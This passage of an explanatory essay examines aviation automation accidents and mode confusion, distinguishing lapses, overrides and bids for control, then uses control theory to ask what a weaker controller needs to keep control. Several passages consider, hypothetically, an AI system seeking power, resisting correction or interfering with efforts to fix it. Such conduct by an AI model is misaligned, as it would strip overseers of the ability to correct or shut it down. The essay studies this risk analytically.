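That is much slower than walking pace, and an officer looking at the sea could not have detected it. The crew could find it only by comparing the displayed position with an independent one.

The bridge system did include such a comparison, at least in principle. According to The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*, the autopilot used the satellite receiver alongside its own dead reckoning and had alarms for a discrepancy. But once the receiver lost its signal and also switched to dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed measurements. Neither accounted for the drift, so they continued to match, and an alarm that would have detected a wildly wrong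 position from the receiver could not detect this error.

BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* reports that the GPS receiver gave a brief alarm, which went unnoticed, and then showed a small "DR" on its display. Only those two letters distinguished an estimated position from a measured one. A second receiver nearby used Loran-C, a radio system based on land stations, and still gave the true position. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and since the GPS appeared to be working, they had no obvious reason to consult it. Comparing the two receivers every hour would have revealed the error on the first day.

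On the second evening, the crew had several chances to find out where they were. A buoy appeared on the radar roughly where the chief officer expected the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, but it was a different buoy, well to the west. The next officer on watch did not see the second buoy he was looking for, but concluded from the GPS that the ship must have passed it and told the master he had seen it. Lookouts meanwhile reported lights that should not have been there. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* notes that nobody told the master about a group of high red lights. When a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of a shoal, the officer acknowledged the report but took no action.

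The officers could have switched to hand steering at any time without resistance from the autopilot. It was following the planned track, as they intended, but from the wrong starting point. After the ship lurched, the master returned to the bridge. Someone increased the radar's range, and Nantucket appeared about 10 miles to the northwest. The officers' conduct was poor, particularly the false report about the buoy. The NTSB's list of contributing factors also included inadequate international standards for training watch officers and for designing and testing integrated bridge systems.

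### A height of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) reported that the left one displayed a height of -8 feet. Nothing marked this measurement as wrong, and the autothrottle responded to it by reducing power as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

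The autothrottle normally closes the thrust levers in the last few feet of a landing, but here it closed them at about 2,000 feet. It always took its height from the left altimeter, which was faulty, while the autopilot in use took its height from the right one, which was working. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the landing path while the autothrottle held the engines at idle. Each system was responding correctly to the height it received, but together they were flying the aircraft into a stall, which is why Lacagnina (2010), in *Automation at Odds*, describes them as diverging.

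The captain was training the first officer on the route, and a third pilot sat behind them to watch for mistakes. They knew that the left altimeter was unreliable, because it had set off landing gear warnings earlier in the descent, but they apparently did not connect it with the engines. The right-hand autopilot was flying, so a pilot could reasonably assume that the autothrottle was also using the right-hand altimeter, and nothing in the manuals contradicted this. The human factors researcher Sidney Dekker, who studied the crew's actions for the official inquiry, treats the accident as an automation surprise in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009). He blames training that left pilots with "buggy mental models" of the automation.

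The timing also hid the fault. Controllers had directed the aircraft onto its final approach late, above the correct landing path, so it had to lose both height and speed. The pilots therefore wanted the engines at idle, and for a while the faulty command matched the correct one. The fault began to matter only when the aircraft had slowed to its landing speed and the power did not come back.

The Dutch Safety Board places the start of the idle thrust at about 2,000 feet and the stall warning just below 500. A rough calculation gives the time between them. On a normal path of 3 degrees, at 145 knots, an aircraft descends about 770 feet a minute, so 1,500 feet would take

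1,500 / 770 ≈ 1.9 minutes.

This aircraft descended faster than that at first because it was joining the path from above, so the thrust was probably at idle for one and a half to two minutes before the warning. The crew wanted idle thrust for part of that time.

The panel displayed RETARD, the mode in which the autothrottle closes the levers for landing. The levers were at idle, the nose was rising, and the airspeed was falling below the speed the crew had selected. All three pilots missed these signs while finishing a checklist they should have completed by 1,000 feet. Lacagnina reports that the pilots did not heed the falling speed until the *stick shaker*, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off.

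The autothrottle could be disconnected with a button on either thrust lever. When the warning came, the first officer began pushing the levers forward but stopped when the captain took over. Nobody had disconnected the autothrottle, so it pulled the levers back to idle. The pilots applied full power about nine seconds after the warning had begun, when the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

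The American pilot James Albright is much less forgiving of the crew. In *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, he complains that the investigators blamed the design and mentioned the crew as if they were bystanders, then adds that he supposes they were. He points out that the same aircraft had gone into the same mode in flight twice before. Both flights landed safely, which supports his view that an attentive crew could cope. Boeing had known that a faulty altimeter could cause this and had reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert a crew. It was wrong about one of the three crews, which is worrying for a known fault on an aircraft in service around the world, although three flights are too few to estimate a rate.

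### MCAS and the 737 MAX

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted against the pilots for minutes, whereas the autothrottle at Amsterdam did so for a few seconds at the end. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too readily. MCAS was supposed to counter this by trimming the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack was high. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

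Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read the angle of attack about 21 degrees too high. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS, which Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, relied on this sensor alone. The aircraft's second angle-of-attack sensor was working, but MCAS did not use it on that flight. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

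Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switch under his thumb and bring the nose back up. But about five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again, because the sensor still indicated that the nose was too high. This went on for most of the last six minutes of the flight. The captain corrected it more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so each activation left the stabiliser a little further nose-down. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

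The crew could tell that something was pushing the nose down, but they did not know that MCAS existed. They were also dealing with the stick shaker and conflicting speed and altitude readings, all caused by the same faulty sensor. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not working because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

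The crew's natural response, pulling back on the column, did not stop the nose-down trim either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had bypassed this for MCAS because pilots would already be pulling back in the manoeuvres for which it was designed. A pilot with years of experience on the older aircraft would therefore pull and expect the trim to stop, but it would continue. The Nagoya crew had faced the same conflict in the opposite direction, pushing against a stabiliser that was moving nose-up.

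Even so, they could have disconnected MCAS. Two cutout switches between the pilots' seats remove electrical power from the stabiliser's trim motor, and the standard procedure is to use them whenever the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, whatever the cause. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, the evening before, had met the same fault. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim, turned the trim wheel by hand and flew on to Jakarta. KNKT found that they did not fully record the problem in the aircraft's log, and that the fault was still there the next morning.

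Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. A single angle-of-attack sensor had again given a false reading. The crew used the cutout switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation, following the procedure that Boeing and the American authorities had reminded airlines of after the first accident. But the stabiliser was already well nose-down and the engines were still at take-off power. As the aircraft sped up, the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

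More than two minutes later, they apparently switched the electric trim back on to use its motor. They gave two short nose-up commands, and MCAS then activated again. The aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off and less than four minutes after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had been able to disconnect MCAS, as the Nagoya crew had disconnected their autopilots, but in both cases the stabiliser stayed where the automation had left it.

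Investigators disagreed over how much of this to attribute to the crew. The Ethiopian authorities focused on MCAS. American investigators accepted that it was a cause, but objected that the final report included too little about the pilots, who had left the power too high. Both are probably right, since the wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed, but a pilot whose control column is shaking and whose nose is dropping has good reason to want more speed. On the first accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators told victims' families that MCAS had relied too heavily on one sensor. A former American investigator told the newspaper that their report confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design.

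Boeing's changes to MCAS show fairly clearly what had been wrong with it. Boeing announced that the system would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the control column.

### Comparing the cases

The three kinds of failure overlap. At Nagoya, the captain recognised the mode within seconds and kept mentioning it, but he misunderstood how to leave it and what it would do when the first officer pushed the control column. The accident is still often described as a case of mode confusion. The Royal Majesty's receiver had lost its data rather than received false data, and its display showed this in two small letters. In the table, "mismatch" means the time during which the automation was doing something the crew did not know about or did not want. It includes any time after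 a disconnection when the stabiliser remained out of place.

| Case | Unnoticed mode change | Commands based on bad sensor data | Opposed the crew's inputs | Length of mismatch | Could the crew disconnect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interflug A310, 1991 | Yes, the autopilot disconnected | No | Yes | About 6 minutes | It disconnected itself, leaving the aircraft out of trim |
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | No, the captain saw it | No | Yes | About 90 seconds | Yes, after 31 seconds, but the aircraft stayed out of trim |
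| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Yes | No, the signal was missing | No | About 34 hours | Yes, at any time |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Only after the stall warning | Under 2 minutes before the warning | Yes, but the crew did so too late |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | About 6 minutes | Yes, but the crew did not use the switches |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Under 4 minutes | Yes, but they could not then trim by hand |

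## Whether mode confusion amounts to automation taking over

Every crew in the table lost effective control for a time, but whether the automation took over depends on what "taking over" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, which a car can illustrate. If the cruise control has switched itself off and the driver believes it is still holding her speed, her control has *lapsed*, because she is wrong about what the car is doing. If the emergency brake slows the car while her foot is on the accelerator, the car has *overridden* her, whether or not she understands why. If the car predicts that she is about to leave the motorway and locks the steering because a detour would make it late, it is making a *bid for control*. A system makes such a bid when it tries to gain or keep control because control helps it achieve something.

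### Sorting the accidents

The Royal Majesty is the clearest lapse, because for 34 hours nobody on the bridge tried to do anything the autopilot counteracted. Air Inter 148 was probably another. The two 737 MAX accidents were overrides, because the crews knew the nose was going down and pulled against it. Some accidents involved both. At Nagoya, the autopilots trimmed against the first officer's push, while the captain may not have known they were on. At Amsterdam, control lapsed until the stall warning, and then the autothrottle briefly overrode the first officer by pulling the thrust levers back.

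Mode confusion is a mistaken belief, so by itself it can only be a lapse. It leads to an override when a pilot acts on that belief and the automation counteracts what the pilot does.

A system trying to keep control would be expected to look for another way to act once the operator had found a way to stop it. Neither the autopilot at Nagoya nor MCAS on the 737 MAX did this, although both appeared to be competing with the pilots for control. At Nagoya, the stabiliser moved further nose-up as the first officer pushed because the autopilot was correcting the flight path. It would have trimmed in the same direction if a heavy load had slid forward in the hold. MCAS started again about five seconds after each of the captain's corrections because it was following a timer and a faulty sensor. When the crew on the evening before the Lion Air accident cut the power to the trim motor, MCAS had no other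 means of moving the stabiliser and did not look for one. The Interflug autopilot even disconnected itself in response to a firm push, which would be odd behaviour for a system trying to keep control.

But none of the systems in these accidents had a model of what its operator might do next, so none could have planned around her. That none tried to take control is therefore little evidence about how a system that does predict people would behave, and thousands more accidents with the same equipment wouldn't add to it.

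Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise hold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether an AI seeks power or resists intervention depends on the system and its constraints.

Describing automation as bidding for control can also mislead pilots. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of training slides, advises caution about calling an automated system another crew member, because the phrase can create false expectations about how the system will behave. A human colleague who felt the captain pushing hard on the controls would probably let go or ask what was wrong, and a pilot who expects the same from an autopilot may keep pushing.

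### The case for calling it a takeover

The best argument for calling mode confusion a takeover is that people on board care about where the aircraft goes. During the last minute of Air Inter 148, the autopilot setting determined where it went, and the crew's formal authority made no difference.

The fullest evidence that this is a general problem comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers that reported to the FAA. In over half of the accidents it reviewed, investigators had found the pilots "peripheral to the actual operation of the aircraft" and not ready to take control. In roughly a quarter, the pilots trusted the automation too much. The group concluded that pilots sometimes in effect delegate their authority to the automation.

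Incompetence does not explain mode confusion well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases from Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence. It warns that excessive trust in automation can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make crucial and even obvious errors.

Pilots' formal authority can shrink too. PARC/CAST found that some airlines tell their pilots to prefer automation to flying by hand. Some newer routes require such precision that hand flying is impractical or forbidden. In these cases people have decided, for good reasons, that the machine should fly. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such delegation does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of control, because people may still be able to revise the arrangement or replace the system. Airlines can still do this, but pilots who seldom fly by hand may become less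 able to take over. Over 60 per cent of the accidents PARC/CAST reviewed involved manual flying errors, though the group could not show how many of these came from lack of practice.

### The case for blaming designers and crews

One objection to the word "takeover" is that the machines did what people had set or built them to do. A pilot probably selected the wrong mode or value on Air Inter 148, and Boeing's engineers wrote the rule that made MCAS push the nose down. Every command in these accidents came from a setting, a sensor or a rule for which some person was responsible. On this view, saying that the machine took over gives designers an excuse and may lead investigators to look for a mysterious fault when they should be examining a display or a training course.

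This objection is right about responsibility, but responsibility is not the same as control. If a mechanic forgets to reconnect a bus's brakes and the bus rolls downhill, the mechanic is to blame even though nobody is controlling the bus. The objection also leaves open how to divide the blame. *Models of automation surprise*, a field study, compared an explanation based on the individual pilot's thinking with one in which pilots and equipment make sense of a situation together. The data fitted the second explanation well. Blaming a single pilot's lapse of attention is therefore often too simple, even when the lapse is real.

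The objection also holds that the crew could regain control of the aircraft by disconnecting the automation, whereas a human adversary would have been harder to override. Disconnecting it worked for the MD-88 captain who pressed altitude hold, and for the Lion Air crew on the evening before the accident.

In the worst accidents, however, switching off the automation was slow, unclear or not enough. The Amsterdam crew noticed the problem too late, and the crew of Lion Air 610 did not know what they needed to switch off. The Interflug crew had nothing left to switch off, because the autopilot had already disconnected itself.

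Nagoya is the hardest case for this part of the objection. The autopilots came on 13 seconds after the first officer's slip and stayed on for 31 seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds after the slip. The time left after the disconnection was therefore

100 − 13 − 31 = 56 seconds.

The autopilots were off for nearly twice as long as they had been on, but the stabiliser stayed where they had put it. The crew of Ethiopian 302 faced the same problem after cutting off the electric trim. Disconnecting automation stops further commands but does not undo earlier ones. Pilots regain control only if they disconnect early enough to reverse what the automation has already done.

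"Takeover" is therefore a fair word for many of these accidents if it means a lapse or an override, but it is misleading if it implies that the machine was trying to win.

### How often it happens

PARC/CAST used several kinds of data, which give different impressions of how common the errors are. It also interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

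| Data | How cases got into the sample | A main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 26 accidents worldwide | They involved control of the aircraft's path or energy | Mode selection errors in 27 per cent |
| 20 major incidents worldwide | Investigators chose to examine them, often because of an unusual failure | No mode selection errors |
| 734 reports to a US safety database | Pilots and air traffic staff volunteered them | Errors in using the flight management computer in about 60 per cent |
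| 9,155 ordinary flights worldwide | Trained observers watched from the cockpit | 63 per cent of automation errors had no consequence |

The figure of 27 per cent is uncertain. It represents seven of the 26 accidents, but an appendix to the same report counts "only two" mode selection errors in the accidents. The appendix then lists two descriptions of errors, so "two" may refer to kinds of error rather than accidents. PARC/CAST does not explain the difference. It does note that investigators may lack the data to identify such errors, especially if the pilots are dead, so the true share could also be higher.

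Even if reliable, the 27 per cent figure is a share of accidents, not of all flights. Errors that cause accidents are common in an accident sample because it contains only flights that went badly wrong. PARC/CAST also left out accidents unrelated to managing the flight path, such as those in which an aircraft strayed onto a runway, so mode errors look more common among accidents than they are.

Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that airlines make 10 million flights, that crews make a mode error on 100,000 of them, and that ten flights end in an accident, three of them after a mode error. Mode errors then appear in 30 per cent of accidents but on only 1 per cent of flights. The chance that a flight with a mode error ends in an accident is

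3 / 100,000 ≈ 1 in 33,000,

while for the other flights it is

7 / 9,900,000 ≈ 1 in 1.4 million.

In this example almost every crew that makes a mode error lands safely, yet a flight with such an error is about 42 times as likely to crash. The share of accidents that involve a mode error, quoted alone, makes these errors seem far more common than they are, while the number of safe landings alone makes them seem harmless. The error may not cause all of the extra risk, because crews probably make more errors on flights that are already difficult.

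Voluntary reports have their own distortions. Nearly 60 per cent of the 734 reports involved an aircraft that had strayed sideways from its route. PARC/CAST plotted them by month and found a peak around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced departure routes based on a new kind of navigation. The airports withdrew the routes to deal with the problems, and the number of reports fell again. The sample therefore reflected a local problem as well as the ordinary rate of error.

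The observed flights are the best guide to normal service. Crews noticed and dealt with 52 per cent of their automation errors before these led to another error or to an *undesired aircraft state*, such as a wrong speed or altitude. Nearly half of the errors occurred during descent, arrival and landing, when crews have the least height and time to recover. In a sample of the flights, observers rated the crew's management of the automation as poor or marginal in about 12 per cent of descents and landings. Just under half of these ratings were associated with some adverse consequence, a broad category that ranges from extra workload to flying through a cleared altitude.

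A more recent survey gives a rate per pilot. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, published in 2017, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about their experience on routine flights. Pilots reported about three automation surprises a year on average, and fewer than 10 per cent of the cases led to an undesired aircraft state. That is fewer than

3 × 0.1 = 0.3 a year,

or less than one every three years for each pilot. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, an assumed figure for short routes, it comes to a surprise on about one flight in 100 and an undesired state on fewer than one in 1,000. The survey relies on memory, and pilots cannot report a mode error that they never discovered. It also counts surprises from any cause, so it is not a rate of mode confusion. Still, with fatal accidents at about one in several million flights, pilots must recover from nearly all of these events.

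### Accidents that automation prevents

Investigators study the accidents that automation causes, but when it prevents one, the flight usually seems ordinary and nobody investigates. PARC/CAST notes that few sources of data record what goes right. This gap affects both sides of the comparison between automation and pilots, because pilots also prevent accidents. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights, and the crews nearly always coped.

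Still, one clear benefit is that pilots now fly sound aircraft into mountains far less often than they used to. PARC/CAST credits terrain warning systems, together with better landing procedures, with significantly reducing these accidents. Air Inter 148 had no such system, and a loud warning before the ridge would have given the crew the information they lacked.

Automation can also help by overriding the pilot. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, lost almost all engine power after hitting a flock of geese and came down on the Hudson River in New York. Just before the aircraft touched the water, the captain was pulling back on his sidestick, but the flight computers limited how far he could raise the nose, which kept the wing from stalling. All 155 people on board survived, and American investigators concluded that this protection had helped.

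A stronger example is an automatic system in the F-16 fighter that can take the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived at full power. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. He then regained consciousness and flew home. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It fully overrode them, but few people would wish that they had remained in command.

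Nobody has a reliable count of the airline accidents that automation prevents. Ko et al. write that cockpit automation and more reliable systems have made abnormal situations less likely, but note that surprises still occur. Airbus's accident statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control on aircraft with computer protections than on the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in that result, and newer aircraft have other advantages, but the difference is too large to dismiss. On balance, automation has almost certainly prevented many more passenger deaths than it has caused, even though it sometimes leaves the crew without control.

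### What regulators changed

Nagoya was one of the accidents that led the FAA to review cockpit automation in the 1990s and, in 2006, to adopt a rule that an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes or pulls against it. The rule did not cover MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off, even though MCAS created much the same conflict with the pilot.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian accident and later than most other regulators. It allowed the aircraft to return in November 2020. Besides changes to MCAS, it required a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, new emergency procedures and simulator training. Pilots moving from an older 737 had previously needed only a short computer course. European regulators let the aircraft return in January 2021 and also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker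 by pulling a circuit breaker. A control column that shakes for the whole flight takes attention the crew needs to find the real fault.

The deeper problem was Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond within a few seconds. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The board recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for the effect of multiple alerts.

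In December 2020, in response to the MAX accidents, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose certain systems to the FAA, including any that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. That description is close to a legal definition of automation that can take over, in the sense of a lapse or an override. The law also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for sorting and displaying alerts. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Partly because of the cost of compliance, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

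The accidents weaken premise 2 of the cockpit argument, that the pilot still controls the airliner. The premise holds for nearly all flights but fails for a few, and the automation on those few had no goals like a pilot's. A defender therefore cannot show that people will control an AI merely by showing that it has no will. The accidents help the critic less than they may seem to, because in none of them did a machine resist correction in the way Russell fears. The autopilots and MCAS opposed particular movements of the controls but did nothing to protect their ability to do so again.

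That difference matters most after the flight. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes a hypothetical loss of control in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control may be very hard. Two crews could not control MCAS, but other people still could. Regulators grounded the fleet for some 20 months while engineers rewrote the software, and the software did nothing to stop them. A system that could try to take control might also interfere with that slower correction.

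## What a weak controller needs to stay in control

The engineers who corrected MCAS were no stronger than the pilots who had fought it, but they had months instead of minutes, knew how the system worked, and could rewrite its software as well as switch it off. A controller can lose control of a machine if it acts faster than she can respond, if she doesn't know what it is doing, or if it gets into a state for which she has no suitable response. The machine's greater strength is not enough by itself to make her lose control, because hydraulic controls let a small pull direct a large force.

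### Speed

Wiener warned that people may react too slowly to control their machines effectively. By the time a driver responds to what she sees, he wrote, the car may already have run into a wall. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs one second to react travels 30 metres before she brakes. If the wall is 25 metres away, she hits it before she can use the brakes, however good they are.

The car at least keeps to a steady speed while the driver reacts. In an *unstable* machine, a small error grows by itself, and it grows faster as it gets larger, as when a pencil falls over from its point. If the error doubles every T seconds and the operator responds after a delay of d seconds, then before any correction it has grown by a factor of

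2^(d/T).

A tilt grows by a factor of 2^(delay/doubling time) before the operator responds, and this formula doesn't include the machine's strength. If her delay is 0.3 seconds and the tilt doubles every 3 seconds, the factor is 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07, so a one-degree tilt has hardly changed when she responds. If the tilt doubles every 0.15 seconds, the factor is 2^2 = 4, so the tilt has reached four degrees and a correction meant for one degree is much too small.

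The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, was worse than this. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains why nobody could expect a pilot to fly it for long without automatic help. Gunter Stein was a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the aircraft's control hardware and software.

An aircraft is unstable when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If a gust raises the nose, the lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes accept instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds. But the lift of any wing acts further forward at lower speeds, so the X-29 became highly unstable when it flew slower.

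In some conditions the aircraft's errors grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. An error would grow about sixfold during a pilot's delay of 0.3 seconds. The flight computers updated their commands 80 times a second, and the error grew by only about 8 per cent between updates. The sensors and control surfaces added further delays, but the computers could still respond while the error was small.

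Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on a fingertip. Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones because they fall faster. The X-29 weighed about eight tonnes and the stick weighs a few grams, but people fail at both tasks for the same reason, so the reason cannot be a lack of strength.

A faster computer does not remove all of the difficulty. Stein shows this with a result by the American engineer Hendrik Bode. A control system's *sensitivity* at a given frequency measures how strongly a disturbance at that frequency affects the machine. Below 1, the controller reduces the effect, and above 1 it makes the effect worse. Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies. For a stable machine the total is zero, so a controller that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify some faster ones. For an unstable machine the total is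 positive:

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions).

Stein calls this quantity "dirt". A designer can shovel it from one frequency to another but can never get rid of any, and an unstable machine starts with more of it.

Stabilising an unstable system makes it more sensitive to disturbances at some frequencies, and a controller has to keep that added sensitivity at frequencies where it responds reliably. For a person balancing a stick, Stein puts the limit at roughly 2 cycles a second, or 12.6 radians a second. If she spreads the added sensitivity as evenly as possible below that limit, her sensitivity is e^(πp/12.6), where p is the rate at which the stick's error grows. This is about 2 for a stick one metre long, 4 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At 12, a very small slip in her timing is enough to lose the stick. More skill can't lower these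 figures, because Bode's integral fixes the total she has to spread.

The X-29's limit was about 40 radians a second, partly because its fuselage began to bend at higher frequencies. Stein's rule of thumb is that this limit should be at least ten times the growth rate, or 60 for the X-29. Several design teams looked for a controller that met the usual military safety margins, but none found one. The X-29 flew under a special exemption, and its computers kept it controllable through 374 test flights without incident.

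Sweden's Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29. One crashed while landing on an early test flight in February 1989, although its control hardware had apparently worked. The control surfaces could move only so fast, and when the computers commanded faster movement, the corrections came late and the aircraft swung further each time. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned the control software, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993 before the next redesign succeeded.

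Every unstable machine has a point beyond which no controller can recover it. Suppose, to simplify, that the error in an aircraft's nose angle grows at 6 times its current size per second, and that the control surfaces can bring the nose back by at most 30 degrees per second. Once the nose is more than 30 / 6 = 5 degrees out of place, the error grows faster than the surfaces can reduce it. Recovery therefore depends on the strength of the available correction relative to the error, not on the pilot's muscles.

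The Chernobyl reactor went past such a point in April 1986. Its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. When more of the water boiled, more neutrons remained, so the reaction grew stronger and boiled still more water. At full power other effects outweighed this one, but at low power the reactor was unstable. Stein estimates from the final surge that the instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, equivalent to that of a stick ten feet long. This is not especially fast, since a stick of that length is easy to balance.

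According to Stein, the trouble began when an operator forgot to engage the mode that would have held the power steady. The power collapsed, and the operators withdrew control rods to bring it back up, until only six to eight remained in the core instead of the required minimum of 30. They had also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When they began a test that reduced the flow of steam, the power rose. The automatic controller drove in every available rod at full speed, but the rods had too little effect and went in too late to stop the rise. The power reached an estimated 100 times the rated capacity and destroyed the reactor.

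Stein says no hardware failed, and blames operators who did not understand the instability and designers who relied on written rules to keep operators away from it. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the design more, partly because the rods could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. On either account, a controller may need to act well before anything looks wrong, because the remaining corrections may be too weak once the danger is obvious.

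### Information

"Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, meaning that people steer by sensing the results of what they do. We may therefore be able to change a machine's course but lack the information that would lead us to do it. He compared this to *ataxia*, in which a patient whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound cannot stand up because the body no longer senses its own position. The crew of Air Inter 148 similarly had working controls but a false belief about their descent.

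Poor information also makes a controller slower to correct errors. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he doesn't learn that he should have stopped production until six months of unsold bottles have piled up. The delay d in the formula therefore has to include the time needed to notice an error as well as the time needed to respond. If an error doubles every 3 seconds and the operator needs 15 seconds to notice it, it grows by a factor of 2^5 = 32 before she does anything. A fairly slow machine with a bad enough display can be harder to control than a fast one with a good display.

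W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, pointed out that a controller can never be perfect if it detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. A simple thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no signal to respond to when the weather changed. Pilots who watch the altitude instead of the mode label have the same limitation, because they can detect a problem only after the altitude is wrong, while the label can warn them earlier.

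The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later put a limit on how much such warnings can help. In a passage quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), they find that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce the uncertainty about a system by at most one bit more than the controller could without that information. An instrument panel that shows the pilot only "climbing" or "not climbing" gives her at most one bit per glance.

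Information is also useless to a controller who cannot interpret it. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must contain a model of what it regulates. The MD-88 captain's model of his autopilot was wrong about what the wheel would do once levelling had begun. Wiener expected this problem to get worse with machines that learn, because designers and operators would no longer understand many of the steps a machine took to reach its conclusions.

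### Range of responses

A controller who reacts in time and knows what is happening may still have no response that works. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits what she can achieve with the responses she has. He explained the law in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) and an earlier textbook.

Suppose a machine can meet 64 different disturbances, its controller has 8 responses, and the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. However she matches responses to disturbances, she has to use at least one response for 8 or more disturbances, because 64 / 8 = 8. Those disturbances lead to at least 8 different outcomes, so she can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8, even with perfect knowledge and instant reactions.

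The general version uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, written H. If D stands for the disturbances, R for the responses and E for the outcomes, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If the 64 disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Eight responses can remove at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, so at least 3 bits remain in the outcome, as much as in a choice among 8 equally likely possibilities.

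A pilot who only has to stay within 100 feet of an altitude might be satisfied with all eight outcomes, but one who has to hold it exactly would fail in most of them. The assumption about outcomes can also be too pessimistic. On a stable aircraft, the effects of many different gusts die away without any action from the pilot, so doing nothing leads to much the same outcome for all of them.

For reasons like these, Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a "limited tautology" rather than a general law, and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways of designing a good controller. That is a fair criticism of people who apply the principle to everything from companies to governments. But a tautology can still be useful where its assumptions hold. For example, an engineer who counts 64 distinct emergencies and 8 distinct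 procedures knows that some procedures are missing.

A controller may also have responses that she never uses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's *intrinsic variety*, what it can do, from its *effective variety*, what it will do. If a heating system is set never to run at full power, its effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. The cockpit of Lion Air 610 had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but the crew didn't use them, so they were part of the cockpit's intrinsic variety but not the crew's effective variety.

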